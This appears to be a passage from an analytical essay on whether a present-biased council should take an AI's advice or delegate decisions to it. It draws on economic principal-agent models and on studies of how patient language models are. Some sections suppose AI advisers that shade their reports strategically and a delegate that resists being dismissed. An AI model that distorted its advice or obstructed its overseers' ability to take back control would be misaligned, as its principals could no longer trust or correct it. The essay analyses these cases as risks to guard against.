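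Dividing the Minnesota gains by the average salary there, which was nearly $60,000, puts the brochure and the defaults on the same scale.

| What people received | Who had to act | Rise in saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Planning brochure | Anyone who wanted to save more | 0.06% (not significant) |
| Planning and balance projection | Anyone who wanted to save more | 0.10% (not significant) |
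| Planning, balance and income projections | Anyone who wanted to save more | 0.14% |
| Automatic enrolment | Anyone who wanted to opt out | 0.6% |
| Automatic escalation, added to enrolment | Anyone who wanted to opt out | 0.2% |
| Enrolment and escalation together | Anyone who wanted to opt out | 0.8% |

The comparison is rough because the brochure figures cover six months and ignore withdrawals, while the figures for defaults are long-run estimates that subtract them. The Minnesota employees also had generous compulsory pensions, so they had less reason to save more. Still, the long-run advantage of automatic enrolment over the full brochure is about four to one. That is large, but much smaller than the ratio of about 31 to one between the 37-point rise in participation and the 1.2-point rise in the share of people changing their contributions.

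Default enrolment is also only partial delegation. The employer makes the choice once, and the employee can undo it at any time and often takes the money out when changing jobs. James Choi and colleagues point to a model in which the present bias that makes automatic enrolment work at first also leads households to spend the savings once they can withdraw them. A delegate that controlled withdrawals would presumably achieve more, but it would also be holding money that people might badly need.

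Deciding for people does not guarantee a patient decision, because the default itself may be set too low. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, many employees stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, including some who would probably have chosen to save more if left to themselves.

### Teaching people to picture the future

Advice might instead try to change how much weight people give the future. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (Alan and Ertac, 2017), which tested a course for third- and fourth-year pupils in Istanbul state primary schools. The course ran for eight weeks, at least two hours a week. In the first story, a girl called Zeynep is saving for a bicycle and uses a time machine to visit one future in which she saved and another in which she didn't. The children then built their own time machine.

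Afterwards, the researchers offered the children real gifts, with more for those who waited. Children who had taken the course asked for 0.82 fewer extra gifts in return for waiting a week, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In a later task, they gave about 23% fewer tokens to the earlier date. The effect remained when the children chose anonymously, so they could not have been just pleasing their teacher. It was still visible almost three years after the course. A year after the course, the children who had taken it were also about 10 percentage points less likely to receive a low grade for behaviour.

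The course was closer to a lesson in foresight, practised until it became a habit, than an instruction to be patient. One story featured twin sisters with different preferences, and the class discussed how one of them might take the earlier treat and never regret it. The children still became more patient, which suggests that foresight and patience are harder to separate in practice than in the equations. A vivid forecast may change how much people value the future as well as what they know about it.

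Teaching patience has clearly worked only on people much younger than those who sit on town councils. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, pooled eleven randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with zero inside the margin of error. The effect was about 0.18 for primary school children and shrank with age until it was indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. It also seemed to fade after about 20 months. Their own trial in rural Uganda gave a one-day financial course to people aged 16 to 82. Fifteen months later, young people were making more patient choices and saving more, but adults had not changed. A longer course might do better.

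### Trials of AI advice

About half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's recommendations every year of their lives. Virtually all of them had built up more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas many real respondents of all ages had saved little. The advice could do people a lot of good, but only if they follow it, as the simulated people did.

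Real people partly follow AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Four in five participants revised their choice, nearly all of them towards the advice, and they typically moved about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

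Partial adjustment could matter for the council that wrongly expects flood damage of £6 million when the correct figure is £16 million. If it moved 37% of the way towards the correct figure, it would expect £9.7 million and still refuse to spend £10 million. If it moved half the way, it would expect £11 million and build. There is no reason to think that councils adjust to flood forecasts by the same proportion as Korean pension savers, but even a perfect forecast can clearly fail to change a decision when it is only partly trusted.

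The Korean result is a little worrying in another way. Given the same table of products, two models from the GPT-4 generation recommended quite different portfolios, and people moved towards whichever one they saw. Which model's advice they saw changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their expected return for that risk. This influence is only useful if the advice is good. The experiment was in 2024, and current models would probably give better advice, but it isn't obvious that people would follow it more closely.

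People can like an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Those who had a conversation preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. A donation isn't a choice between now and later, and people may hold firmer views about charity than about pension funds. Still, the result suggests that satisfaction scores would be a poor measure of whether an AI adviser helps.

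AI seems better at changing beliefs. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes a chatbot that Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross built to correct mistaken ideas about money. Users moved away from those ideas, and the change lasted, although So warned that the effect depends on the type of chatbot. For an ignorant principal, correcting mistaken beliefs may be most of what an adviser needs to do.

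*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools six trials with adolescents and young adults and finds an effect on health behaviour of 0.11 standard deviations (range 0.03 to 0.19). This effect is small but probably real. A randomised trial registered as *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* is testing AI tools in a college course until May 2027, with financial behaviour among its outcomes.

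Researchers have also tried exercises like the Turkish children's time machine with adults. In *Future You* (2025), 92 people talked to an AI version of themselves three decades older, through text, voice or an animated face. All three versions strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves, but the experiment didn't measure saving, and nobody has yet shown that such conversations increase pension contributions. *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* found that similar brief exercises at a Dutch music festival were associated with healthier snack choices, though people chose the snack straight after the exercise.

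### Governments that take advice

Randomised trials of advice to governments are rare, but *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a good one from Brazil. The team told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points, which is impressive for a short briefing. But the letters cost almost nothing and bring in money quickly, so even an impatient mayor has reason to send them.

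Governments often fail to adopt even cheap, quick improvements. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their own communications. The cities adopted the changes they had tested in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. Adoption depended most on whether the city was already sending out a letter or message that it could alter.

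Most of the evidence on decisions that require a sacrifice now for a benefit decades later comes from comparing countries. Central banks are the usual example of handing the decision over. A government can often raise employment somewhat before an election by accepting higher inflation later, and in the 1980s the economist Kenneth Rogoff explained why it might appoint someone more averse to inflation than itself. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, where governments kept more control. Growth and unemployment were no worse where the banks were independent.

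But countries choose their own central banks. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it pushes successfully for both low inflation and an independent bank. Such a bank may then be more a result of a country's patience than a cause of it. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that independence still had an effect on inflation after correcting for this. In separate work on more than 100 countries, they found a significant effect in only a minority. Legal independence can also give a bank little protection in practice. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation there passed 80% in 2022.

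Fiscal councils are public watchdogs that check or produce a government's budget forecasts, and most have no power over the budget itself. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that governments in 33 countries overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and complied better with their own budget rules. Debrun and Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, linked better budgets to councils with features such as real independence and a strong presence in public debate.

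The selection problem is just as bad here, and it can bias the results in either direction. A government may set up a fiscal council because it already intends to be careful, which makes councils look effective. Several euro-area countries strengthened their councils under outside pressure during or after a debt crisis, which could make councils look useless. Governments can also get rid of them. Hungary's council lost its staff and most of its budget at the end of 2010, less than two years after it began work, when a new government disliked its criticism.

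Britain's Climate Change Committee is a particularly clear example of how governments can accept long-range advice without making adequate plans to follow it. The committee recommends legal limits on emissions many years ahead, and governments set the first six of these carbon budgets at the levels it recommended. The sixth, which Parliament approved in 2021, requires a 78% cut from 1990 levels by 2035. Yet in July 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The committee isn't a neutral judge, because it was assessing whether the government had followed the committee's own advice. Still, this looks a lot like the present-biased council that planned its drains a year ahead and then refused to pay for them.

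Commissioners for future generations are weaker still. Israel's parliament created one in 2001 with the right to comment on new laws, and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner had real investigative powers from 2008, but a reform at the start of 2012 made the post a deputy to the general ombudsman. Wales still has its commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer publicly but need not follow. The commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it, against the planning inspector's recommendation. The first minister cited the cost as well as the environment, so the government might have cancelled it anyway. There are too few of these offices to estimate an average effect, but the short lives of the Israeli and Hungarian posts suggest that advisers have little protection when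 their advice is unwelcome.

The body that makes decisions has a stronger record than the one that only advises, but it also has an easier job. A central bank has a single numerical target and learns within two or three years whether it met it. There is no comparable record for a body with the power to make decisions about floods or the climate over 50 years, because governments have hardly ever created such a body.

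### Why elected councils wait for the flood

Voters are part of the reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American federal spending on disasters with county votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent money on disaster relief. Spending on preparation won it no detectable votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

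By that standard the town's drains are a poor investment, since each pound spent on them saves only £1.60. If the incentives are too weak to get projects built that save $15 for every dollar spent, they are unlikely to get the drains built.

These are patterns in votes and spending, not experimental results, and they don't show what voters were thinking. Voters may not have known about the preparation, since a prevented flood is harder to notice than a relief cheque. If that lack of knowledge explains the pattern, an AI adviser would probably do more good by answering residents' questions than by reporting only to the council.

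### What would be different with an AI adviser

More accurate forecasts alone would probably not have improved the weak results. The Minnesota projections were simple arithmetic, and people reacted more to the example amounts than to the assumed rate of return. The climate committee had difficulty getting policies adopted mainly for reasons other than ministers doubting its numbers. A more capable AI would improve the forecasting, which was already working fairly well.

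An AI adviser has some practical advantages over a brochure. It can be there when the decision comes up, such as when someone leaves a job and is about to cash in their savings. It can answer the person's own objections. It can also fill in the form, and the Minnesota results suggest that help with the steps may matter as much as the projection. A good AI adviser would therefore probably beat $85 a year, perhaps easily, but no trial has yet followed such advice for as long as the effects of automatic enrolment took to fade.

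AI could also weaken defaults that rely on inconvenience, even as it improves advice. Choukhmane finds that a model can reproduce how people behave under automatic enrolment if changing their contributions costs them the equivalent of about $250. An AI assistant that does the paperwork in a few seconds would remove much of that cost, including for people who want to opt out and spend the money.

A forecast's effect on a government depends largely on what happens after it is made. Chile's system falls between advising and deciding. Independent experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the economy's underlying growth, and a budget rule turns those estimates into a spending limit. Politicians still choose the rule and how to spend the money, but they can't raise the limit by assuming a higher copper price. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2013), Frankel credits this separation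 with keeping wishful thinking out of Chile's budgets, although later governments loosened the rule's budget target.

A town could copy this by resolving to fund any flood defence that an AI forecasts will save at least one and a half times its cost. The drains would meet that test. The council could repeal the rule, but only in public, and the AI would have no authority to spend anything. The rule would also give contractors a strong reason to tamper with the forecast.

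## When is handing over the decision better than asking for advice?

A council that uses a rule to turn a forecast into a budget still controls the rule. Letting an AI choose what to build gives up more control, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when that kind of delegation is better than asking for advice. Their models give surprisingly strong support for delegation, but mainly because economists assume that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker will distort its advice.

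### An adviser who wants bigger drains

Suppose the council can spend anything from nothing to £10 million on drains, which the model writes as a number a between 0 and 1. By the council's own preferences the best amount is x. The council doesn't know x and thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The AI knows x but would rather spend a little more, x + b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal:

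council's loss = (a − x)²

AI's loss = (a − x − b)²

Let b be 0.1, so the AI always wants to spend £1 million more than the council would. If the council believed every figure it heard, the AI would do best by adding £1 million to each one. A council that understood this would subtract £1 million, which would give the AI a reason to add more, and precise figures would soon be useless to the council. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser in this position ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth.

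With b = 0.1, there can be at most two ranges. The AI reports "small" when x is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. The council spends the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the AI's ideal spending is 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the AI gains nothing by misreporting on either side of the line. The "large" range is wider because an adviser that always wants more spending is less believable when it calls for high spending.

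Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works out what this costs. With n ranges, the council's average loss is:

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

With two ranges and b = 0.1, the council loses about 0.031 on average if it takes the AI's advice. If it hands over the decision, the AI always spends x + 0.1 and the council loses b², or 0.01. If it ignores the AI and spends 0.5, it loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Taking square roots gives typical errors of £1 million with the delegate, £1.8 million with the adviser and £2.9 million with neither.

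| Bias b | Council decides alone | Strategic advice | Delegation | Delegation with a spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

In this model, delegation beats strategic advice whenever the advice conveys any information. The delegate uses everything it knows and misses by the same modest amount each time, while the adviser has to withhold most of what it knows to be believed. Delegation stops being worthwhile when b² exceeds 1/12, or b exceeds about 0.29, while advice stops working at 0.25. Between those two values, the council should delegate the decision to the AI, even though it would be right to ignore the same AI's advice.

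In the last column, the AI can spend any amount up to 1 − b. This small restriction keeps delegation better than deciding alone until b reaches 0.5, but the council has to know b to set the cap.

### How much uncertainty the delegate removes

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than consult it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

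That condition needs care for decisions about the distant future, because the principal may be very uncertain and the AI not much better informed. Ottaviani also considers an adviser whose information is exactly right with probability q and pure noise otherwise, and who can't tell which. The council's expected loss from delegating is then (1 − q²)/12 + b², so delegating beats deciding alone only if b is below about 0.29q. The value of q might be close to 1 for next month's river levels but 0.3 for flood damage in 2060, where a bias of 0.1 would already be too large. A council should therefore tolerate the least bias in a delegate on long-range decisions, even though it needs the most help with them.

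Delegation also loses its advantage when the decision is a simple yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, find that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome in such cases if the agent's bias is small. Whether to build the original drains at a fixed price of £10 million is a decision of this kind. A patient AI recommends building whenever expected damage is above £10 million, while a council with a β of 0.5 wants to build only above £20 million. If the council thinks damage is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £32 million, a recommendation to build raises its estimate to £21 million. It discounts that to £10.5 million, which is still more than the price, so it builds. Since the council would follow every recommendation, it gains nothing by giving up the decision.

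If damage could be at most 24, advice to build would imply damage of only 17, which the council counts as 8.5. The council would refuse, so the advice would achieve nothing. A delegate would still build in that case, but that would be worse than never building by the council's present preferences.

Garfagnini and colleagues also find that advice is strictly better than delegation when the principal has useful information of its own. For example, a council may know that half the houses at risk are due for demolition. It could tell the AI, but officials don't always know which facts an AI is missing. If the council makes the final decision, it can take those facts into account itself.

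### Vetoes and short menus

Dessein finds that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The full plan that waits for the council's approval is an example of this arrangement, in which the AI decides but can be overruled. The veto probably does harm because an agent that expects to be overruled designs its proposals to get approved, which brings back some of the distortion that delegation was meant to remove.

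This result doesn't always hold. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, shows that a veto is better than delegation if it makes the agent drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. That seems a good explanation of why councils vote on contracts.

A decision-maker can also keep the final decision but give up some options in advance. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives the example of university tenure, where the university limits itself in advance to promoting or dismissing a candidate at the end of a probationary period. Restricting the options makes advice more honest, because the adviser can no longer gain by exaggerating slightly.

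In the drainage example with b = 0.1, the council could announce that it will consider only the sizes 0.15, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.85. The AI recommends one of them, and the council always finds it best to agree, because each alternative on the list looks worse given what the recommendation reveals. The average loss is about 0.012, close to the 0.010 under full delegation and well below the 0.031 under unrestricted advice. At b = 0.2, limiting the choice to 0.29 and 0.71 gives an average loss of about 0.039, slightly less than under full delegation. Adding more options can increase the loss, because the council becomes tempted to pick the one next to the AI's recommendation.

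Both delegation and the short menu depend on the council keeping its word. Ottaviani points out that delegation helps because it commits the principal to decisions it would want to change if it saw the facts. A council that can take back the decision at any moment has made a weaker commitment. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal that faces this problem repeatedly and works out the best arrangement for every discount rate. Such a principal's main reason not to overrule an agent today is the value of the agent's cooperation later. A short-sighted council puts little weight on later cooperation, so it is probably the kind of principal least able to resist overruling a delegate.

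### When the disagreement is about patience

Economists built these models with biased experts in mind, such as financial advisers on commission. Applying the models to patience extends their work. The conclusions in this part follow from the formulas, but none of those economists published them.

A difference in patience can produce exactly the constant b that the model needs. Suppose each unit of drainage costs c today, and each further unit prevents less damage than the one before, with the benefit falling by s per unit. A council stops adding drains when β times the benefit of one more unit equals c. A fully patient AI stops when the benefit itself equals c. The gap between the two schemes is:

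b = (c/s) × (1/β − 1)

If c/s is 0.1, a council with a β of 0.5 has a gap of 0.1 from the patient AI. At a β of 0.75, the gap is only 0.03. At a β of about 0.26, the gap reaches 0.29, the point where the council would rather decide alone than delegate without a cap. The council that counts nothing after the election doesn't fit the model, because its ideal scheme is no drains, whatever the AI knows.

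Suppose an honest adviser reports x exactly and the council spends x. The loss is zero under the council's present preferences. Its long-run preferences drop the extra weight on the present, so they favor spending x + b, and the loss under them is b². A patient delegate would spend x + b itself, making the loss b² under the council's present preferences and zero under its long-run ones.

| With b = 0.1 | Loss by present preferences | Loss by long-run preferences |
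|---|---|---|
| Patient delegate | 0.010 | 0 |
| Honest adviser | 0 | 0.010 |
| Strategic adviser that is patient | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Council decides alone | 0.083 | 0.093 |

So once the adviser is honest, the economic theory no longer supports delegation. The dispute is about which of the council's preferences should count. A present-biased council would endorse its long-run preferences a year before the decision. If it took honest advice then and signed a contract for x + b, its long-run loss would be zero without a delegate. If the council has a settled preference for the near term, a patient delegate would act against its preferences at every date, so delegation could be justified only by the interests of future residents.

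Honest advice also does well by the standard that favours the delegate. The council loses 0.093 by deciding alone, and honest advice removes 0.083 of that, or about nine-tenths, because at this value of b ignorance is a much bigger problem than impatience. Advice removes a smaller share of the long-run loss when the gap in patience is large, and only a quarter at b = 0.5.

The third row is bad for everyone, including the AI. A patient adviser that shades its reports gets worse decisions, by its own standard, than it would if the council could trust it. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that in this kind of model both sides prefer more informative communication, however large the bias. But something other than the adviser's decision to be honest today has to make its honesty credible, because a council that believed it would give it a reason to exaggerate tomorrow.

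Coarse reporting can help a little. Wolitzky shows that fully honest advice is possible when x can take only separate values and the bias is small. If x could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, an AI with a bias of 0.1 would report truthfully, because the next value up would overshoot its ideal by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1. For larger biases, the council would need an adviser built or trained to report accurately regardless of what the council does with the answer.

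### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

The best-known argument for choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from the principal's is Rogoff's case for an inflation-averse central banker in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Inflation raises employment only if it comes as a surprise after employers and workers have agreed on wages. But workers expect it and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets inflation with no gain in employment.

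A simple version shows how a different banker helps. Society's loss is π² + (y − 1)², where π is inflation and y is employment relative to its normal level. Employment rises with any inflation beyond what people expected, and it also moves with shocks that the banker can see but wage-setters couldn't. The banker puts a weight of w on the employment term, whereas society's weight is 1. If the shocks have a variance of 4, average inflation is w and society's expected loss is:

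1 + w² + 4(1 + w²)/(1 + w)²

A banker who shares society's preferences has w = 1, which gives a loss of 4. One who cares only about inflation has w = 0 and gives a loss of 5, because inflation stays constant and employment absorbs every shock in full. The best banker has a w of about 0.53, which reduces the loss to about 3.5. Rogoff likewise concluded that, in general, the ideal banker cares more about inflation than society does, but not infinitely more.

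The lesson seems to apply to patience too. A delegate that cared only about floods would keep building through a recession, or in a year when the town needed the money for a hospital. Dessein reaches a related conclusion, that the principal sometimes does best by giving control to an intermediary. A moderately patient AI could perhaps play that role between a short-sighted council and a very patient AI.

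The analogy is imperfect, though, because Rogoff's banker does much of the good before making any decision, as people who expect low inflation ask for lower wages. An AI's patience doesn't lead contractors to charge less for the drains it orders. Independent central banks may have a decent record on inflation, but part of the mechanism behind it is this effect on expectations, which the AI lacks.

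### Delegating when nobody is sure what the delegate wants

All of these models assume that the principal knows how the agent's preferences differ from its own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) think this is unrealistic for AI and treat the AI's beliefs and values as uncertain. They consider how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and situations open to it.

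Being willing to hand over every possible decision takes an extraordinary amount of trust. Even if the AI has exactly the principal's values, the principal must satisfy a condition called total trust:

E_principal[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

If the council learned that the AI expects flood damage of at least 16, the council would have to expect at least 16 too. The same would have to hold for hospital admissions, bond yields and everything else. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when the AI's values may differ from the council's, the council would also have to agree with the AI's ranking of the available actions after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants. A delegate chosen because it is more patient than the council does not meet this condition, at least by the council's present preferences.

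Handing over a particular kind of decision requires much less. The principal should delegate if the expected losses from wrong decisions, minus the expected gains from right ones, are no higher with the AI deciding than without it. The total for each decision-maker must cover the problems it would face, because an AI with greater reach will face different ones.

One of the paper's examples can show what advice adds. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so without help she opens it. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box, but he values every outcome either 4 too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. If he decides for her, she gets about 1.92 on average, so she shouldn't delegate. If he told her what he had ruled out, she would get about 2.33. Bob's information is useful to Alice, but she does worse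 by delegating because he would decide according to his own values.

Handing over the decision can be better than asking for advice when the delegate has options that the decision-maker lacks. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he can also open two good boxes that she can't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, her average is about 0.67 and his is 1.9. An AI that negotiates with hundreds of contractors at once might have this advantage, which the council couldn't get from a forecast. But the AI's extra options might also include bad ones, such as borrowing against the town hall.

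### How far this carries over to AI

A real AI's bias may have nothing to do with patience. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) model an AI adviser whose rewards depend on the conversation and not on what happens afterwards. Such an adviser earns rewards by seeming helpful, which may mean stressing surprising facts. In one of their examples, all the adviser's statements are accurate but a rational user gains nothing from them. Researchers can measure how patient language models are, but even a perfect measurement would not reveal biases of this kind.

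For a given average bias, uncertainty also increases the expected loss, because losses grow with the square of b. An AI that is certain to have a bias of 0.1 gives the council a loss of 0.01. Suppose another AI has a 90% chance of sharing the council's preferences completely and a 10% chance of having a bias of 1, which would make it always want to spend £10 million too much. Its average bias is also 0.1, but its expected loss is 0.1, ten times as much and more than if the council decided alone. A hard limit of £10 million reduces that loss to about 0.033, which makes delegation better than deciding alone. When a delegate's aims are uncertain, limits on what it can do may matter more than small improvements in its expected alignment.

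Believing everything a strategic adviser says can be worse than letting it decide. Ottaviani considers an adviser that can't tell sceptical users from trusting ones. If half of its users are sceptical, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 reports 0.2 above the truth to everyone. Sceptics correct for this and lose nothing. Trusting users lose 0.04, four times what they would have lost by letting the adviser decide. An honest adviser wouldn't exaggerate, but a council that assumes honesty without checking takes a risk that formal delegation within a limit might have contained.

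The models also treat each decision as separate, so they count the harm from a bad delegate only once. Suppose the council appoints the uncertain AI, with no spending limit, to make one such decision a year for 20 years. The total loss would be about 1.67 if the council decided alone and 2 if it appointed an AI it could never dismiss. If one year were enough to find out whether the AI was biased, and the council could then dismiss it, the total would fall to about 0.26, so the council should clearly try the AI.

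But if the bias becomes visible only when the flood comes 17 years later, the total is about 1.73 and delegation is again the worse choice. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that trial and error becomes less useful for learning as the stakes rise. Even this calculation assumes that the council can take the decision back in year 17, though for all 17 years the delegate's long-run objective will have given it reason to make that difficult.

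## How patient are AI systems when they choose for someone else?

The economic case for a patient delegate assumes that the principal knows how patient the delegate is. A language model's patience results from training, and researchers can only estimate it from the model's behaviour. They have used questionnaires, deadlines, financial advice, hypothetical marshmallow tests and simulated votes, and their estimates depend heavily on the method.

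### Small prizes, now or later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. Each question offers a smaller prize today or a larger one later, such as $31 now or $85 in seven days. The answers give an estimate of k in this formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

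Here A is the size of the prize, D is the delay in days and V is what the prize is worth today. A higher k means less patience, and a prize has lost half its value after 1/k days. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so someone who follows it can reverse their plans much as the present-biased council did.

The human controls had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 180 days worth about $30 now. All the models had a k below 0.005. Claude and Gemini were at 0.0016, which makes the same $100 worth about $78 now. On this evidence, the models are several times more patient than people.

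The researchers also tried another method on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each question, they searched for how large the later prize had to be before the model would wait for it instead of taking the money now, up to a limit of 20 times the immediate prize.

| Who answered | k from the questionnaire | $100 in 180 days is worth | Median k from the switching points | $100 in 180 days is worth |
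|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | 0.013 | $30 | not tested | |
| Claude, Gemini | 0.0016 | $78 | not tested | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 | 0.018 | $24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 | 0.057 | $9 |

Both Qwen models are less patient than people when measured by the switching method. The estimate for Qwen3-8B is especially uncertain because the model had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. Asking for reasoning first didn't resolve the uncertainty either. With that prompt, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week and gave inflation as one of its reasons.

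The formula may not fit some models, because no value of k can describe a model that accepts less compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the extra reward for waiting, then estimated how much extra each model required. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, though it discounted only weakly over short periods. Letting models reason before they answered generally made their choices more consistent, but didn't remove these oddities about time.

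*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites an earlier study with the opposite result, in which Goli and Singh (2024) found language models less patient than humans. Both the models and the tests have changed a great deal since then, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to each.

Even a reliable k would be a poor guide to spending on drains. At a k of 0.0016, an AI would pay £10 million to prevent £16 million of damage only if the flood were less than 375 days away. At the human figure of 0.013, the limit would be 46 days. People do pay for things that take longer than that to pay off, so a curve fitted to small prizes over a few months can't be extrapolated to decades.

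### Deadlines and the order of the options

A delegate also has to notice when a distant reward will arrive too late to be useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by putting 960 investment questions to 30 models. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most also included a deadline for the results to count. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option can pay out in time, so choosing the ten-year option is clearly a mistake.

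The small model at the centre of the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, made this mistake about half the time. This was because it nearly always picked whichever option came first in the question at these deadlines, and the researchers had listed each option first equally often. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in essentially every case, and a few other frontier models scored at least 95%.

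The researchers suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, because they choose the short-term option for every deadline under ten years and the long-term one at ten. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because the larger sum always arrives at ten years and a perfect reasoner would switch at the same point. Changing the payout date to seven years would distinguish the two explanations. The results for deadlines of 20 and 50 years are better evidence, because both options pay out in time and the smaller Claude models went back to choosing by position.

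The order of the options also mattered when the question had no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Its 55% average therefore mostly reflects a tendency to choose the second option, not moderate patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did prefer the long-term option, choosing it 94% and 88% of the time, and order had only a small effect on their choices.

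That preference doesn't show much patience, though. Anyone who discounts the future by less than about 18% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. If the flood is 17 years away, building the drains makes sense only at a discount rate below about 2.8% a year, so a delegate could choose the $100,000 every time and still not build them.

### Patience in financial advice

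Advice about saving over a whole life is closer to the drainage decision. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's financial recommendations every year, and worked out how patient someone would have to be to choose the same savings themselves. They searched for the annual discount factor and level of risk aversion that made a standard economic model best match the wealth and investments produced by the advice.

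The discount factor, δ in the notation used for the council, was 1.034. A value above 1 means the future counts for more than the present, so a benefit 30 years away would count about 2.7 times as much as the same benefit today. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra had similar discount factors of 1.054 and 1.032.

The advice leans heavily on rules of thumb from personal finance, and probably nobody at these companies decided that old age matters more than youth. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of a person's wealth, a familiar rule for retirement. Simulated people who followed the advice also cut their spending by about half after losing a job, even when they had plenty of savings, some of which a patient person would have used.

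The wording of the request also changes the result. When the researchers replaced ordinary people's questions with a structured one that set out the person's finances and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the discount factor fell to 0.990. At that rate, a benefit 30 years away is worth about three-quarters as much as the same benefit today, which most economists would find unremarkable.

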